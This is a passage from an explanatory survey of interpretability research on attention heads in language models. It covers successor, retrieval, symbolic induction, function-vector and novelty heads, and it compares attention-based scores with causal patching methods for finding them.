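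The head also responds to something more abstract than the token it attends to. Gould and colleagues found directions in the residual stream that tokens share when their places in a sequence end in the same digit, such as "2", "32" and "February". When they subtracted the direction for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head favored "eighth", as it would for "seventh". When the new digit was at least as large as the old one, these edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Edits to a smaller digit worked much less well, because the head has a general bias towards larger numbers that these directions do not capture.

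### Retrieval heads in long texts

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and ask the model a question that only this sentence answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used the test to look for heads that fetch the answer. They credited a head with copying a token if two things were true as the model generated that token:

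- The position with the head's largest attention weight was inside the needle.
- The token at that position was the one the model generated.

The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that a head copies in this sense. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero.

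One needle was about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, San Francisco. With the top retrieval heads masked, the model recommended going to the beach instead. With fewer heads masked, it typically recalled part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. Masking 50 heads, about 5% of the total, brought the needle score below 50 in every model, while masking random heads lowered it much less.

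Masking the heads also reduced F1 by up to 23.1% when Mistral-7B answered questions about recent news articles. Masking had little effect when the model answered general-knowledge and math questions immediately, but it made the answers worse when the model reasoned step by step, because the model missed details in the question. One would expect these results from heads that fetch information from the prompt.

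The score worked well for groups of heads and literal copying, but it is less convincing for individual heads. It checks whether the attended token matches the model's output, not whether the head helped to produce that output. A head like 10.7, which attends to the token that the model is about to copy and then suppresses it, could get a high score.

An ordinary induction head could also score well. Once the model has generated "Dolores", an induction head would attend to "Park" in the needle, which would raise its score. Wu and colleagues consider retrieval heads distinct from induction heads because they respond to what the question asks for, but a score averaged over the whole needle may not distinguish the two kinds of head. *HeadMem* found that heads' prefix-matching scores correlated with its own measure of retrieval in every model it tested.

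### Revising the retrieval score

Much of the later work has changed which attention counts. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that the original score misses heads that find relevant passages without copying them word for word. Its replacement adds up the attention from the question to the passage containing the answer. In the notation of *DySCO* (2026), which uses these heads to help models with long texts, the score is

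score(h) = Σ A_h(i, j), summed over tokens i in the question and tokens j in the relevant passage

This score has no condition on the model's output, so a head that helps the model paraphrase can score well. But removing that condition also removes the only evidence in the original score that connected attention with what the model did.

A head may attend to a passage for reasons unrelated to the question, such as the passage's position. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, therefore scores each head by its attention to the passage for the real question minus its attention for an uninformative one. Suppose one head gives the passage 0.30 of its attention for the real question and 0.28 for the uninformative one, while another gives it 0.15 and 0.01. The second head scores higher, 0.14 against 0.02, even though it attends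 less to the passage.

The choice of score affects which heads researchers find. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compared a quick measure of how often a head attended most strongly to the needle with a stricter one based on attention from each token of the answer. In an OLMo model, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.54. The time of measurement also affects which heads are found. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) scored heads separately for each generated token and found that the active heads changed from one token to the next. Disabling the heads active at a given moment harmed the model's performance, and other heads could not replace them.

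All of these scores rely on attention. Gema and colleagues instead ranked heads by their direct effect on the correct answer. They argue that attention is adequate when the model has to repeat the needle, but misses heads that transform what they read.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, chose retrieval heads by activation patching and path patching. They point out that later components may override a head that attends strongly to the right token, while a head with diffuse attention may carry the information that matters. They made pairs of texts that differed only in the answer, such as one number in place of another, and measured the lead of the original answer's logit over the alternative's. A head's importance is

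importance = (lead when intact − lead with the head patched) / (lead when intact − lead on the altered text)

If the lead is 6 on the intact text and −6 on the altered text, and patching one head reduces the intact lead to 5.4, the head's importance is 0.6/12 = 0.05. In Qwen3-1.7B, only 29 of the 448 heads had an average importance of at least 0.01. Removing the few most important heads destroyed most of the model's ability to find the needle, while removing the same number of random heads had far less effect.

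Tan and colleagues used the ranking to build a model that keeps ordinary attention in a quarter of its heads and uses a faster approximation in the rest. On simple retrieval within the original context length, the model scored 98.7 when the heads ranked most important kept ordinary attention and 59.4 when randomly chosen heads did. None of the five selection methods they compared was based on attention, so the result supports choosing heads carefully but doesn't show that patching selects them better than a retrieval score does.

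Random controls can also be misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HeadMem* found that removing some random sets of heads was very damaging because each happened to contain one critical head. With that head excluded, removing any of the five random sets left the model with a score between 69.0 and 86.1, compared with 54.4 after removing the detected retrieval heads. A comparison with only one or two random sets could easily have made random heads look more important than the retrieval heads.

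### Heads that follow abstract patterns

Yang and colleagues measured causal effects first and examined attention afterwards. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a rule, followed by an incomplete third. For the rule ABA, the prompt might be "fig oar fig, hex pod hex, yam elm", and the answer is "yam". The tokens were random, so the model could not rely on familiar associations, yet it was right 95% of the time.

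To find heads that represent the rule, they paired this prompt with one that follows the rule ABB: "oar fig fig, pod hex hex, elm yam". The answer is again "yam", but here it is the second item of the last group instead of the first. If a head carries the answer's role, inserting its output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should make the model favor the second item there, "elm". If the head carries the token "yam", the answer should stay the same. The test can distinguish these cases because neither prompt has "elm" as its answer.

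In another pair of prompts, the rule stayed the same and the last two tokens changed places, which identified heads that carry the token. The results suggested three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, mark each example's last item with its role. They attend from that item to the earlier copy of the same token.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict the role of the missing item. They attend from the end of the prompt to the last items of the earlier examples, "fig" and "hex".
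3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, turn the role into a token. They attend to "yam" and promote it. Yang and colleagues chose this name independently of the needle test.

A reader going by attention patterns alone would have been right only about the retrieval heads. A symbolic induction head mostly takes the role of the tokens it attends to, although its attention to "fig" and "hex" would lead the reader to expect the model to repeat one of them. The symbol abstraction heads look like duplicate-token heads, and Yang and colleagues think they also take position rather than identity from the token they attend to. A comparison of the heads' outputs supports this, although the outputs of both kinds of symbolic head kept some information about the tokens.

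Removing the top heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to near zero. In the control, which removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, the effect was comparable only after almost all heads were removed. Removing random heads would have been a harder test. The patching scores came from only 20 prompts per rule, and the attention patterns were weighted averages over ten heads, so individual heads may differ from the average.

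Scores for symbolic induction heads had a correlation of 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, which suggests that these heads are largely distinct from standard induction heads, despite their name. The same scores had a correlation of 0.82 with a measure of function-vector heads, so symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads may be mostly the same heads.

### When causal and representational tests disagree

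A head can also represent a task clearly without contributing much to the answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared function-vector heads, which they selected by activation patching, with heads that represent a concept the same way regardless of prompt format.

The researchers used seven concepts, such as antonyms and translation, in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for each pair of prompts in a set of 1,050. A head got a high concept score if prompts about the same concept produced similar outputs, even in different formats. The sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs is called a "concept vector".

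In four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the two methods selected mostly different heads. The top 20 by each method had at most four heads in common. The top 100 had 28 in common in Llama-3.1-8B and 6 in Llama-3.1-70B, compared with about 10 and 2 expected by chance, so the two properties are weakly related. Patching between formats, for example from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts, still picked out the function-vector heads.

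The function vectors mixed the concept with the format. In one test, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a prompt that combined antonyms with translation into French and ended with "salty". They added an antonym vector taken from prompts in a different format. The table shows the results.

| Vector | From open-ended English prompts | From multiple-choice prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | "sweet" rises by 56 points | An opening bracket rises by 53 points |
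| Concept vector | "sweet" rises by 49 points | "sweet" rises by 35 points |

Concept vectors can therefore influence the model when researchers add them with enough strength, but the patching results suggest that the model mostly does not depend on them in normal operation.

Neither method uses attention weights, but Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) examined them in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* Their models completed sequences such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. Pinier and colleagues noticed two attention profiles among the heads whose outputs most resembled human brain recordings on the same task. "Novelty" heads attended to the item that appeared only once, and "repetition" heads attended to repeated items.

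In AAABAAA, the novelty heads attend to the token the model has to produce. But when the researchers removed heads from Llama-3.1-70B in order of how well they matched this profile, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 63.5% after 800 heads. Removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%. Across 17 models, removing novelty heads never lowered accuracy by over 0.3 percentage points more than removing random heads did. This extra loss reached 43 points for function-vector heads and 11 for repetition heads.

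These heads attended to the right token but had little causal importance. However, the novelty profile is much less specific than the induction pattern. On average, 47% of a model's heads matched it, while only about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B had a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more. Pinier and colleagues compared the shape of each profile after removing general preferences for certain positions, so a head could match while giving the novel item only modest attention.

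### Comparing the heads

The table uses four of the six features from the previous section. It omits value-vector length, which few of these studies measured, and the choice of test, which depends on the experiment. It also includes previous-token heads, whose pattern recovered 99% of their effect in Redwood's substitution test, and the concept-copying heads that copy whole words.

| Head | Attention follows a rule for arbitrary tokens | Raises the attended token's logit | Reads mainly the token's identity | Acts directly on the logits | Would the pattern alone give the right answer? |
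|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, when copying | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Induction, in the two-name task | Yes | Not what matters here | No, position | No | No |
| Previous-token | Yes | Not its main role | Yes | No | Only where it attends, not why |
| Name-mover | Tested on names | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative name-mover | Yes, for predicted tokens | No, lowers it | Yes | Mostly | No, wrong sign |
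| S-inhibition | Unknown | No, later heads avoid it | No, mostly position | No | No |
| Successor | No | No, raises the next item | No, place in a sequence | Mostly | Only with the OV circuit |
| Retrieval, in long texts | Depends on the question | Often, for literal copying | Varies | Varies | For groups, when copying |
| Concept-copying | No, needs whole words | Not necessarily | No, a word's meaning | Often not | Partly |
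| Symbolic induction | Yes | No | No, mostly its role | No | No |
| Novelty | Roughly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
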